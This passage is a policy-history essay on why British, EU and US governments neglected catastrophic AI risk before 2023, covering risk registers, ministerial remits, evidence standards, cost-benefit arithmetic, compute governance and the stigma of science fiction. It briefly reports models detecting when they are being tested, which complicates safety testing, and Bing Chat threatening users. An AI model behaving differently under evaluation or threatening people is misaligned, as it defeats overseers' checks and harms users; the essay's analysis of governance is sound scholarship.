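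A government could overlook catastrophic risk through routine procedure. When a cabinet gives a new subject to an existing ministry, officials there describe it in terms of their existing duties and legal powers, because anything they propose must rest on those. Other ministries comment on the passages that affect them. If a danger falls outside everyone's duties, no official drafts the paragraph about it, defends the paragraph when colleagues want to cut it, or asks the finance ministry for money.

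From 2018, the British government's position was that existing regulators should handle AI, each in its own field. Several regulators were therefore responsible for fairness, which came under equality law, data protection law and the financial regulator's rules on treating customers fairly. No regulator had a comparable duty to prevent the loss of control of an advanced system. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the government admitted that issues might "fall between the gaps" of regulators' mandates. It also worried that AI regulation could become "framed narrowly around prominent, existing cross-cutting frameworks" such as data protection, although the range of harms was much broader.

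### Britain's separate owners for AI and for disasters

In the UK, the business and digital ministries shared a unit called the Office for AI. All three are listed as publishers of the government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, was responsible for extreme risks.

Lord Clement-Jones chaired the Lords committee that called AI's real risks "mundane" in 2018, and he later sat on another Lords committee, on extreme risks. The Minister for Digital and Culture presented the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which was addressed to Clement-Jones. A year later, the Minister for the Cabinet Office presented the reply on extreme risks.

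In principle, the Cabinet Office should have caught any danger that the AI officials missed. Its main tool was the National Security Risk Assessment, a confidential list of about 130 risks in its 2019 edition, with a public version called the National Risk Register. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) explains how officials compiled it:

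1. Each department looked for risks within its own policy area.
2. It wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one.
3. After outside experts had reviewed the scenario, officials scored its likelihood and its impact from one to five. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase.
4. A lead department took responsibility for planning against the risk.

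This procedure made it hard for AI catastrophe to get onto the list. Each department looked for risks only within its own remit, so the departments most likely to nominate it were the two trying to make Britain an AI superpower. The time horizon was also short, because officials decided whether to include a risk based on how likely it was to occur within two years.

If officials had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% over 30 years, spread evenly, the chance in any two-year period would have been about 0.7%. That would have lowered the risk's likelihood score by more than a full point. If they had expected advanced AI only in the last ten years, the chance in the next two years would have been close to zero and the risk would not have qualified.

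Roger Hargreaves, who ran the assessment, defended the two-year limit to the Lords by saying that uncertainty grows over longer periods. That is true, but it is a reason to give a wide range of estimates for the later years, not to leave them out. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the same inquiry: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

### What the Lords asked for and what they got

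The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee began work during the COVID-19 pandemic and took evidence on AI in January 2021. Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk complained that the government's risk assessment considered only the immediate future (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He said technological risks called for immediate action, though they would not reach their full extent for years.

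Stephen Cave, who ran another Cambridge centre, on the future of intelligence, didn't want the government to list AI as a single risk alongside flooding. He compared it to steam power. A committee that had treated the steam engine as a single risk 200 years ago might have tried to stop engines exploding and missed the industrialisation of warfare. Cave thought it sensible to make one department accountable for each risk, but warned that this could isolate departments from one another. He wanted them to start from bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI might contribute.

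In December 2021 the committee concluded that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks. It asked the government to look five years ahead, and to add a 15-year assessment for the most significant risks, the unlikely ones and those that build up slowly. It also found that a new office for science and technology strategy would look for emerging technologies, but there were no plans to use the results in the risk assessment. The Cabinet Office secretariat in charge of the assessment couldn't compel departments to plan together and didn't formally audit their plans.

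The UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) was friendly but only partly in agreement. Ministers agreed to measure risks over "up to 5 years" where appropriate, but kept to about two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, and promised a separate method for slow-building ones. They did not take up the 15-year assessment, and they put off deciding whether to appoint a chief risk officer. The public register of 2017 had already rated the likelihood of pandemics over five years, so the five-year horizon was not entirely new.

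In January 2023 Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords whether the government would ever look more than five years ahead. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, answering for the government, agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years", according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

Even the committee's 15-year horizon would have ended before the dates by which surveyed researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. Officials making a 15-year assessment would still have had to estimate the chance of an earlier arrival, an estimate that planners need. But the short horizon and the belief that AGI was far off did their damage together, and it is hard to say how much either would have done alone.

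The pandemic also shows that a risk can have an owner and still be managed badly. The government had ranked pandemic influenza among its most serious risks since 2010, with the health department in the lead. Officials concentrated on flu, and the 2017 register put the toll from other new infectious diseases at up to 100 deaths. By November 2021, more than 166,000 people in Britain had died with COVID-19 recorded as a cause. One witness told the Lords that the education department had no specific policy for a pandemic. If a department had owned the risk of AI catastrophe, the register would at least have had a page on it, but the government might still have had no plan.

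### The EU's power over products

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market. The Commission argued that separate national rules on AI would break up that market. It also relied on the EU's power over data protection to limit police use of biometric identification.

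The Commission modelled the AI Act on product-safety law. The provider of a high-risk system would check it against a list of requirements, document the results and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and lifts. This procedure suits a product with a known purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. It did not cover a model that a company was still training and had not yet sold or put to use.

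The proposal also excluded AI built or used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission explained that such uses fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which national governments control. The proposal therefore left autonomous weapons, one of the more obvious ways AI might kill many people, to those governments.

Yet the treaties allowed the Commission to address catastrophic risk. The final Act of 2024 rests on the same two treaty articles, and it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble also mentions problems controlling systems that do not follow human intentions. The EU's limited powers can explain why its rules look like product rules, but not why the 2021 version left out catastrophic risk.

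### What Congress told its commission to study

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act signed in August 2018. It told the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security, and gave it a list of topics to cover. The first was "the competitiveness of the United States in artificial intelligence". Later items covered investment, the workforce, foreign rivals, the ethics of military AI, and the risks of using AI in war, including "escalation dynamics".

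The commissioners largely did as Congress had asked. Their 2021 report has one part on defending the country and another on winning the technology competition. They warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). They also urged Washington to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which fits the instruction to study escalation. Congress had not listed AGI among the topics to study, and the commissioners said little more about it than that it was decades away.

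But Congress had also let the commissioners study any other matter they thought relevant to the common defence, and loss of control of a powerful AI system would surely have qualified. The statute therefore explains why they began with competitiveness better than why they did not go further.

This explanation is harder to apply to the White House. In 2016 its science office had a remit wide enough to cover AGI, so officials there could not say the subject was another department's job. They examined it and then set it aside.

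### The British sentence on AGI

A ministry's remit did not always determine whether it addressed the risks of AGI. The *National AI Strategy* was published by two ministries concerned with growth, yet it said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unpredictable changes that AGI would bring to Britain and the rest of the world. No other major government had included such a statement in its national strategy.

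Nobody seems to have publicly claimed authorship of the sentence. One plausible influence is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank on extreme risks. Its report *Future Proof*, published three months earlier, had urged the government to monitor AI progress better and bring in more technical expertise. In the strategy, the government promised closer monitoring and an evaluation of its technical expertise. The match is suggestive, but many people were giving ministers similar advice, and it doesn't show who got the sentence in or who agreed to keep it. CLTR later argued in its evidence to the House of Commons' *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* that extreme risks might need regulation that cut across sectors.

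The next paragraph of the strategy turns to dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The UK government then divided up the work:

| Body or programme | Task |
|---|---|
| Office for AI | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks |
| National Resilience Strategy | Review the approach to emerging technologies |
| Ministry of Defence | Set out how it would develop and use AI |
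| National AI research programme | Support safety through its emphasis on AI theory |
| Central government and the "national security apparatus" | Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue |

Several bodies had a task, but none was responsible for preventing a catastrophe. The Office for AI came closest, but its job was to coordinate an assessment. It could not compel developers to do anything, and it belonged to the two ministries whose success depended on AI growing quickly.

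The follow-up was modest. The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022. In July the government issued a policy paper on regulation in which, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, it asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". A regulator could easily have classed AGI as hypothetical. If the Office for AI finished its assessment of long-term risks before 2023, it does not appear to have published it. The white paper on regulation, due in early 2022, came out in March 2023 and took a "pro-innovation" approach.

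By August 2023 the prime minister was talking regularly about AI safety, mostly in diplomacy, while the white paper still prioritised avoiding rules that might stifle investment. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) attributed this divergence to a lack of clarity and agreement about how to classify AI's risks. Ministerial remits would also explain it, because a prime minister handles summits and a technology ministry handles investment. A simpler possibility is that the prime minister's priorities changed after the white paper came out.

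The sentence therefore counts against the strong version of the remit explanation, in which officials cannot write about anything outside their duties. A weaker version is still fairly plausible, because although someone got AGI into the document, no department's reputation or budget depended on what happened next.

### Whether remits are a cause or an effect

The most serious objection is that governments set these remits themselves. The British government announced the Office for AI in the same 2017 Industrial Strategy that made AI one of its "Grand Challenges". Ministers had already decided that AI was about growth, so they gave it to the officials responsible for growth. Congress likewise put competitiveness in the statute because legislators were already worried about China. In both cases the remit looks more like a result of the framing than its source.

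The objection is weaker for arrangements that predate the policy debate about AI. Nobody wrote Article 114 with AI in mind. The British risk assessment dates from the early 2000s, and views about superintelligence did not shape its practice of listing separate events, each with an owner. Remits can also preserve a framing after the reasons for it have weakened. Officials hired in 2018 to promote AI companies would still have had that job in 2022, whatever they had come to think about language models.

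Comparing people in the same government at the same time would help to separate the two. If the remit matters, people without a department to run should talk about catastrophe more freely than those with one. There is a little evidence of this. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Ritchie and colleagues note that the speech did not immediately lead to any policy. But this is only one speech, and Johnson liked colourful phrases.

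A better test would be a government that assigned the risk to someone before it became a popular cause. The United States came close. A bill introduced in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, became law that December and required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, including those from emerging technologies. The resulting assessment, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024, had a chapter on AI, as the remit explanation predicts. But this is weak evidence, because by 2024 almost any such assessment would have covered AI, even without a statute.

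The drafts of the British strategy and departments' comments on them would be more informative. If an official proposed a stronger passage on AGI and colleagues replied that it was a matter for the Cabinet Office, then the division of responsibilities held the subject back. If they replied that the danger was far-fetched, the division was a symptom of that doubt, and moving AI to another ministry would have changed little.

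## Evidence rules and the lack of policy tools

Even an official clearly assigned to work on catastrophic AI risk would have had little to show a minister in 2018. No AI system had caused a catastrophe or come close, and researchers who had estimated the probability of one disagreed widely. No laboratory had an accepted test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control, and no remedy had a record of working. Civil servants are supposed to base their advice on evidence and recommend things a government can do. Perhaps they left catastrophic risk alone because they were following these rules.

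The people most worried about AI did little to make rules easier to write. In 2016 Bostrom's institute offered the White House four "shovel ready" research topics, in a submission that MIRI excerpted. The topics were reward hacking, supervising a system that gets little feedback, building a system that lets people interrupt it, and inferring what a system's users want. An official could fund work on these questions but couldn't turn any of them into a rule for companies.

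### The demand for a quantifiable risk

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made this argument most plainly in a submission to the White House that year, which MIRI also excerpted. He doubted that a runaway malevolent AI was a real-world possibility and wrote that officials should "refrain from framing discussions of AI in alarming terms" in the "absence of any quantifiable risk". He expected AI to improve medical diagnosis and help people with impaired sight or hearing, and he thought private developers were already ahead of the government in thinking about AGI. He wanted officials to work with those developers and promote consumer education.

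Hagemann's rule is sensible as advice about tone, because an official who presents a guess as a known danger misleads the public. But it doesn't distinguish risks that lack a number because they are tiny from risks that lack one because nobody has measured them.

Governments also prepare for dangers whose probability they can't reliably estimate. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) accepted that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and compared the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. The Pentagon plans for an invasion without an agreed probability. But O'Shaughnessy argued that leaders are far less equipped to judge claims about AI than claims about Taiwan, especially when the media and investors reward hype. That was probably true in 2016 as well, when a defence minister had decades of intelligence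 reports on Taiwan but nothing similar on superintelligence.

No document shows that the White House acted on Hagemann's advice, but some politicians reasoned the same way. When Elon Musk urged American governors to regulate AI in 2017, one objected to writing rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with.

### What a cost-benefit appraisal would have shown

Finance ministries usually judge a proposal by adding up its costs and benefits in money. They give a value to each death prevented, and they discount the future, so a benefit 30 years away counts for less than the same benefit today. The arithmetic doesn't support blaming discounting for the neglect of distant catastrophes.

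Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 67 million people in Britain 30 years from now. Suppose also that the government values each life at £2 million and discounts at 3.5% a year, which are roughly the figures British officials use.

1. The loss would be 67 million × £2 million, or £134 trillion.
2. A 1% chance of it is an expected loss of £1.34 trillion.
3. Discounting for 30 years means dividing by 1.035^30, or about 2.8, which leaves about £480 billion today.

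Even if the catastrophe were 100 years away, a constant 3.5% rate would leave £43 billion. Discounting alone therefore does not explain the neglect. The difficulty is the 1%, which no official could have defended. The answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Assumed chance of catastrophe in 30 years | Expected loss today |
|---|---|
| 5% | £2.4 trillion |
| 1% | £480 billion |
| 0.01% | £4.8 billion |
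| One in a million | £48 million |

The 5% is the median answer AI researchers gave in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, though they weren't asked about a 30-year period. A scientist who thought superintelligence was a myth might have given a lower probability than the one in the bottom row. A Treasury economist had no way to choose between these estimates.

Governments also had no way to know how far a given measure would lower the risk. If the chance really was 1%, a £100 million programme would pay for itself by reducing it to 0.9998%, a change too small for any experiment to detect. Officials could use the same calculation to justify almost any project with AI safety in its title, including one that made matters worse, so finance ministries have good reason to distrust it.

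The £2 million figure is also questionable here. Economists derive it from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and the £134 trillion total is about 50 times what Britain produces in a year. A lower value per life would reduce the total but not make it trivial.

No government seems to have published an appraisal of this kind before 2023. The example shows that the usual rules could have justified spending on catastrophic risk if someone had been willing to defend the inputs, but it isn't evidence that any official attempted the calculation and gave up.

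### Precaution as an alternative

The precautionary principle lets a government restrict something that might do serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. The EU's treaties adopt it for environmental policy. A strong version for AI would make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, which would move the burden of proof from the regulator to the company.

Thierer (2023) argues against this in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He prefers "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop AI. He argues that refusing permission does hidden harm because some products and jobs never come to exist and people miss lessons they would have learned by trial and error. Heavy restrictions could even add to existential risk by depriving society of technologies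 that reduce other dangers. He also complains that people worried about "AI risk" seldom define it precisely enough for a regulator to use.

The complaint about definitions is fair, because a law has to specify which systems it covers, and "superintelligence" would have been little help to someone drafting one in 2018. But trial and error works only if people survive the error. Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for pervasive police use of facial recognition, where a force can at least drop a bad system, yet he rejects bans and pauses aimed at a harm that might be permanent. His position makes sense if precaution should depend on the quality of the evidence, but if it should depend on whether a mistake can be undone, the possibly permanent harm calls for more precaution than facial recognition does.

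In November 2020 the White House budget office adopted something close to Thierer's position. It told agencies to weigh costs and benefits before regulating AI, and to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. After that, an American official who proposed licences for advanced AI would have been arguing against written instructions. But the guidance came too late to explain the decisions of 2016, and it applied only in the United States.

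O'Shaughnessy opposed licences for training advanced models partly because small companies and open-source developers would struggle to comply. He thought measures aimed only at superintelligence were especially likely to bring "steep costs in exchange for minimal benefits". The costs are real, but the benefits are minimal only if the danger is remote or a licence wouldn't reduce it, which was disputed.

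### The tools governments already had

The American government was influencing AI before it had an AI strategy. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a patchwork of research funding and rules for AI-related technologies that amounted to de facto policy. Government grants had supported the graduate research of Google's founders and the research that led to Siri.

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), from Oxford, gave the fullest list of policy tools before 2023. It reviewed ten that the US government had under existing law, and ranked them by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security. Three were in use and likely to expand: research funding, limits on foreign investment, and export controls. Tighter visa vetting came next, then easier visas for skilled workers. Secrecy orders on patents, voluntary screening of research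 papers, the Defense Production Act, and antitrust cases ranked lower. The "born secret" doctrine, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone produces it, came last. Fischer and colleagues thought that a similar law for AI would provoke a backlash, and that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

They gave three pairs of motives for using these tools. The government might want to equip its own forces with AI or deny it to a rival's, strengthen its own industry or weaken a rival's, and learn about AI research or keep a rival from learning about it. They didn't list preventing accidents, partly because their question was about national security. They also excluded any new law that Congress might pass. Still, they worked at Bostrom's institute, and a worried official would have found plenty of ways to compete with China in their catalogue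 but hardly any to make American AI safer.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Before 2023, Fischer and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine why and how" the government would apply it to AI. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report on their largest training runs. Since even specialists had not foreseen this use, it would be harsh to blame ordinary civil servants for missing it.

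*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) compared nine policy proposals outside national security. It found that audits before release and accountability afterwards would probably have the most effect but be the hardest to adopt. It ranked ethics statements, which governments had published in large numbers, among the lower priorities.

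### Computing power as a lever

A more promising tool for catastrophic risk was control over computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why it suits regulators better than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects with four useful properties:

- Large training runs are hard to hide, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
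- A seller can refuse to supply someone with chips.
- Officials can measure computing power and check what companies report.
- Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making advanced chips.

A government could use these properties to find out who is building the most powerful models, direct computing power towards safer work, or stop a reckless project. This partly solves the problem of definition, since a law can refer to an amount of computation without mentioning superintelligence.

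Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out, in a 2018 paper, the importance of computing power for governing AI. The idea was therefore available for most of the period, but it was new, and six years later they still described the field as in its infancy. They also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and would miss small specialised systems that can be dangerous without much computation.

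In October 2022, less than five years after Hwang's paper, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It had found a way to use computing power as a policy tool, and it used that tool to hold back a competitor. Officials seem to have developed tools for the problems they already wanted to solve, so the shortage of tools for preventing catastrophe was partly a result of the neglect of catastrophic risk that it is supposed to explain.

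### The dispute over evidence standards

Researchers did not argue openly about how much evidence a government needs until after 2023, when California considered a bill requiring developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) said that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard". It called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, for example, restricting it achieves little. The paper also proposed a blueprint matching possible discoveries to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what AI will do could still agree on how to react. Five days after the paper was published, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed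 the bill, saying California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never published a report on why.
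- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but its subtler biases are harder to find.
- New kinds of disaster leave no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence on AI with those the tobacco industry made in the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect for the years before 2023, because researchers had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, but nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence for AI companies to cast doubt on. A better precedent, which they also cite, is the ozone layer. Scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, although their prediction rested on chemistry that other laboratories could check. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays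 that used the chemicals responsible, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

People can also keep demanding evidence after it exists. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem", although researchers had been measuring that discrimination since at least 2016.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguished substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of information may be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, which would produce the missing information. The researchers listed 15 process measures, including registers of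 advanced models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

The two groups agree more on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and an early-warning system, and thought a register of capable models might help. A duty to register a model is hardly "highly committal", so their standard would not have ruled one out in 2018. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration but less so for outside risk assessments, which would have achieved little before anyone knew what to test for.

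What counts as evidence also varies by field. Medical regulators expect clinical trials, while finance ministries base decisions on forecasts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, accepts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. Governments before 2023 had already used forecasts to estimate how much AI might add to growth.

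### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Reports, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The reports recommend no particular policy.

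Governments know much more about AI's dangers now than they did in 2018, but they know more about some than others. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, for example, but still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future abilities. Someone who insisted on observing harm before acting on loss of control could therefore still be waiting.

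Waiting also doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that safety testing before release had become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of danger because they couldn't show that the models were safe, which is much the same reasoning that Thierer didn't want governments to impose on them.

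### Asteroids

Governments have funded work on at least one kind of catastrophe that nobody alive has seen. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in several hundred thousand years, so the chance of an impact in any 30-year period is about 0.01% or less. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years, and it had done so by 2011. In 2005 Congress set a harder target for smaller asteroids, which NASA missed.

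The 5% chance of extinction that AI researchers gave is hundreds of times higher than the asteroid figure, so a low probability can't explain why governments didn't act. But the asteroid figure comes from craters and counts of objects in the sky, while the AI figure is a collection of guesses. Astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and they don't have to argue about whether a large impact would be harmful. In 1994 they watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as big as the Earth. NASA could show politicians the results of their spending by reporting what share of the asteroids it had found.

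NASA had no tested way to deflect an asteroid when it started searching for them. It first changed an asteroid's course in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small one and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. For the previous 24 years, the government had mainly funded searches. Officials could have approached AI in the same order, starting by counting the largest training runs and tracking what the resulting models could do. The White House had suggested something like that tracking in 2016. However, astronomers can search the sky without anyone's permission, while most large training runs take place inside private companies, so a government that wanted a full count would have had to make those companies report their runs.

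## The fear of sounding like science fiction

An official who wanted to make companies report their training runs would have had to tell ministers why. In 2018 an honest answer might have been that a machine could one day escape human control, an idea most people knew from films. So perhaps some officials worried about catastrophic risk but kept quiet because raising it would have ruined their reputation for good sense.

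### How worried people can look unworried

Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for a situation in which members of a group each hide an opinion and wrongly conclude that nobody else shares it. In a study from the early 1990s, Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought other students were.

Something similar could happen when officials draft an AI strategy. Suppose ten of them meet, and four privately think that loss of control deserves a paragraph. Two of the four would say so if one other person had said it first, the third would need two others, and the fourth would need three. Nobody goes first, so each of the four leaves believing that nobody else sees merit in the idea, and the minutes record a consensus that did not exist. If a respected outsider had raised the subject, two officials would have backed her and the other two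 would have followed, without anyone changing their opinion.

The first person to warn of an AI catastrophe bears the whole risk of looking foolish, while everyone shares the benefit if the warning is right. The risk is greater for politicians, because opponents can quote the remark for years.

The theory is hard to test, because the minutes of a meeting would look the same if the people there didn't believe in the danger. But if stigma rather than disbelief kept them quiet, they should have sounded more worried in private than in public, and some should have admitted their earlier worry once the subject became respectable.

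### Fiction in official documents

Officials who did write about advanced AI often mentioned fiction too. The 2016 White House report noted that the scenario in which machines escape control "has long been the subject of science fiction stories". The Stanford panel began its sentence about superhuman robots with "Unlike in the movies", and JASON thought AGI got more attention from science fiction writers and the public than its success warranted. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI contrasted the murderous robots of popular culture with a more mundane reality.

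The British government's National AI Strategy of 2021 is better evidence of stigma. It says that the government takes the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, but first concedes that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and assures readers that the concern is not confined to the fringes of the field. The government evidently expected some readers to find the passage odd, but published it anyway.

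The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, studied these associations with Stephen Cave's centre at Cambridge. Its report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in December 2018, drew on four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, politicians and others. An official from the digital ministry spoke at the last one, on how to talk about AI. Participants heard that an analysis of a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles had found loss of control to be a recurring theme in films about AI. Fictional AI is often a violent humanoid because filmmakers need a body to show and a conflict to drive the story. British news outlets had come to favour pictures of the Terminator for articles about AI safety, which probably made it harder to interest ministers in the subject.

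The Royal Society warned that "false fears" could distract from bias and privacy, and lead governments to regulate too heavily or spend time on something that needed no regulation. In its announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Society said it wanted more varied portrayals of AI to secure public confidence in the technology's potential. An official could easily have concluded that well-informed people didn't talk about machines taking over.

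Some people at the workshop on earlier technologies did think that fear had helped the nuclear industry build safety into its culture, and the Royal Society suggested that extreme fears might bring safety into AI research early too. But it quoted a 2014 newspaper article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek as an example of "grand hopes" for AI. The quotation ended with their statement that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, leaving out the next sentence, which warned that it might also be the last. The cut is defensible because the passage was about hopes, but it made four people who were warning about AI look like enthusiasts.

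None of this shows what officials privately believed, because the workshops were about public discussion and nobody there measured whether civil servants were hiding their opinions.

### Who has said that they held back

Direct testimony is scarce. The best from before 2023 is a Twitter thread by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously run policy at OpenAI. Clark (2022) wrote on 6 August 2022 that it was "functionally impossible" to publicly discuss the problems of AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said that anyone who tried was signing up to be "pelted with rotten vegetables, or called a bigot", and that people at most AI policy meetings frowned on the idea of building "general" and "intelligent" systems.

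Clark had promised one "spicy take" for every like, which rewards exaggeration, and he worked for a company rather than a government. He also described two penalties, being pelted with vegetables for seeming ridiculous and being called a bigot for seeming not to care about the victims of biased software. The second has more to do with the quarrel between the AI ethics and AI risk communities than with science fiction.

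He is the best source for the stigma explanation, but in the same thread he also gave evidence for two rival ones, disbelief and a lack of policy tools. He wrote that many people in AI policy assumed no system based on machine learning could be truly smart, and that progress did not change their minds. He also wrote that bias got attention because people could measure and audit it, while many long-term problems went undiscussed because "no one has a clue what to do about them".

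Jack Clark's own conduct is ambiguous. He testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018 as OpenAI's strategy and communications director, nine days after the company published its Charter on AGI. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) concentrates on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. Fear of ridicule could explain those topics, but a government that expected AGI would also need measurement and forecasting, and Clark said in 2022 that he spent almost a third of his life making graphs because numbers were the best way to change policy.

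In 2022, an engineer who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory gave a similar account of AI researchers. The engineer recalled that raising AGI safety with colleagues, even over lunch, was a faux pas, and that they found it distracting, rude and low-status.

The other recollections all date from after 2023, when people had more reason to present themselves as having been right early:

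- **Clark, March 2025.** He said that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year about their views on AI, especially its speed. This implies that they had been holding back, but apparently they were still doing so in 2024, when leaders were already discussing catastrophe. Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted the remark on his blog, suggested another reason for restraint when he said that he usually ignores such predictions from laboratories that are raising money.
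- **Helen Toner, 2025.** Toner helped to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* said she had seen a need to prepare for transformative AI since 2016. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the centre described its subject in 2019 as AI and national security. It did work on national security, including China's access to chip-making machines, so the label was no disguise.
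- **Dean Ball, about a year after the US AI Action Plan of July 2025.** Ball was the plan's main staff drafter at the White House. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he described it as a document for present-day Washington, written with somewhat more "AGI-pilled" future readers in mind, meaning readers more convinced that AGI is coming.

Of the people on this list, Ball comes closest to describing an official text that meant different things to two audiences. But his account concerns 2025, and he may have been trying to keep a coalition together rather than avoid ridicule.

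In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), Toner described a risk that people used to be unable to discuss "in polite company". She meant people forming relationships with AI companions, not catastrophe, so embarrassment evidently kept more than one subject out of AI policy.

No minister or civil servant seems to have publicly admitted hiding worries about AGI before 2023. Some of the people in government who were most likely to be worried had been open about their views. Jason Matheny, one of NSCAI's 15 commissioners, had worked at Bostrom's institute and published a 2007 paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He went on to run the US intelligence agencies' research arm and work in the Biden White House. Dominic Cummings discussed nuclear and AGI safety in a March 2019 blog post and became Boris Johnson's chief adviser four months later.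 Cummings enjoyed provoking people, so he is a poor guide to what an ordinary civil servant would have dared to write. Still, neither man's career suggests that an interest in extinction risk ruined a person's prospects in government.

### Evidence that people simply didn't believe it

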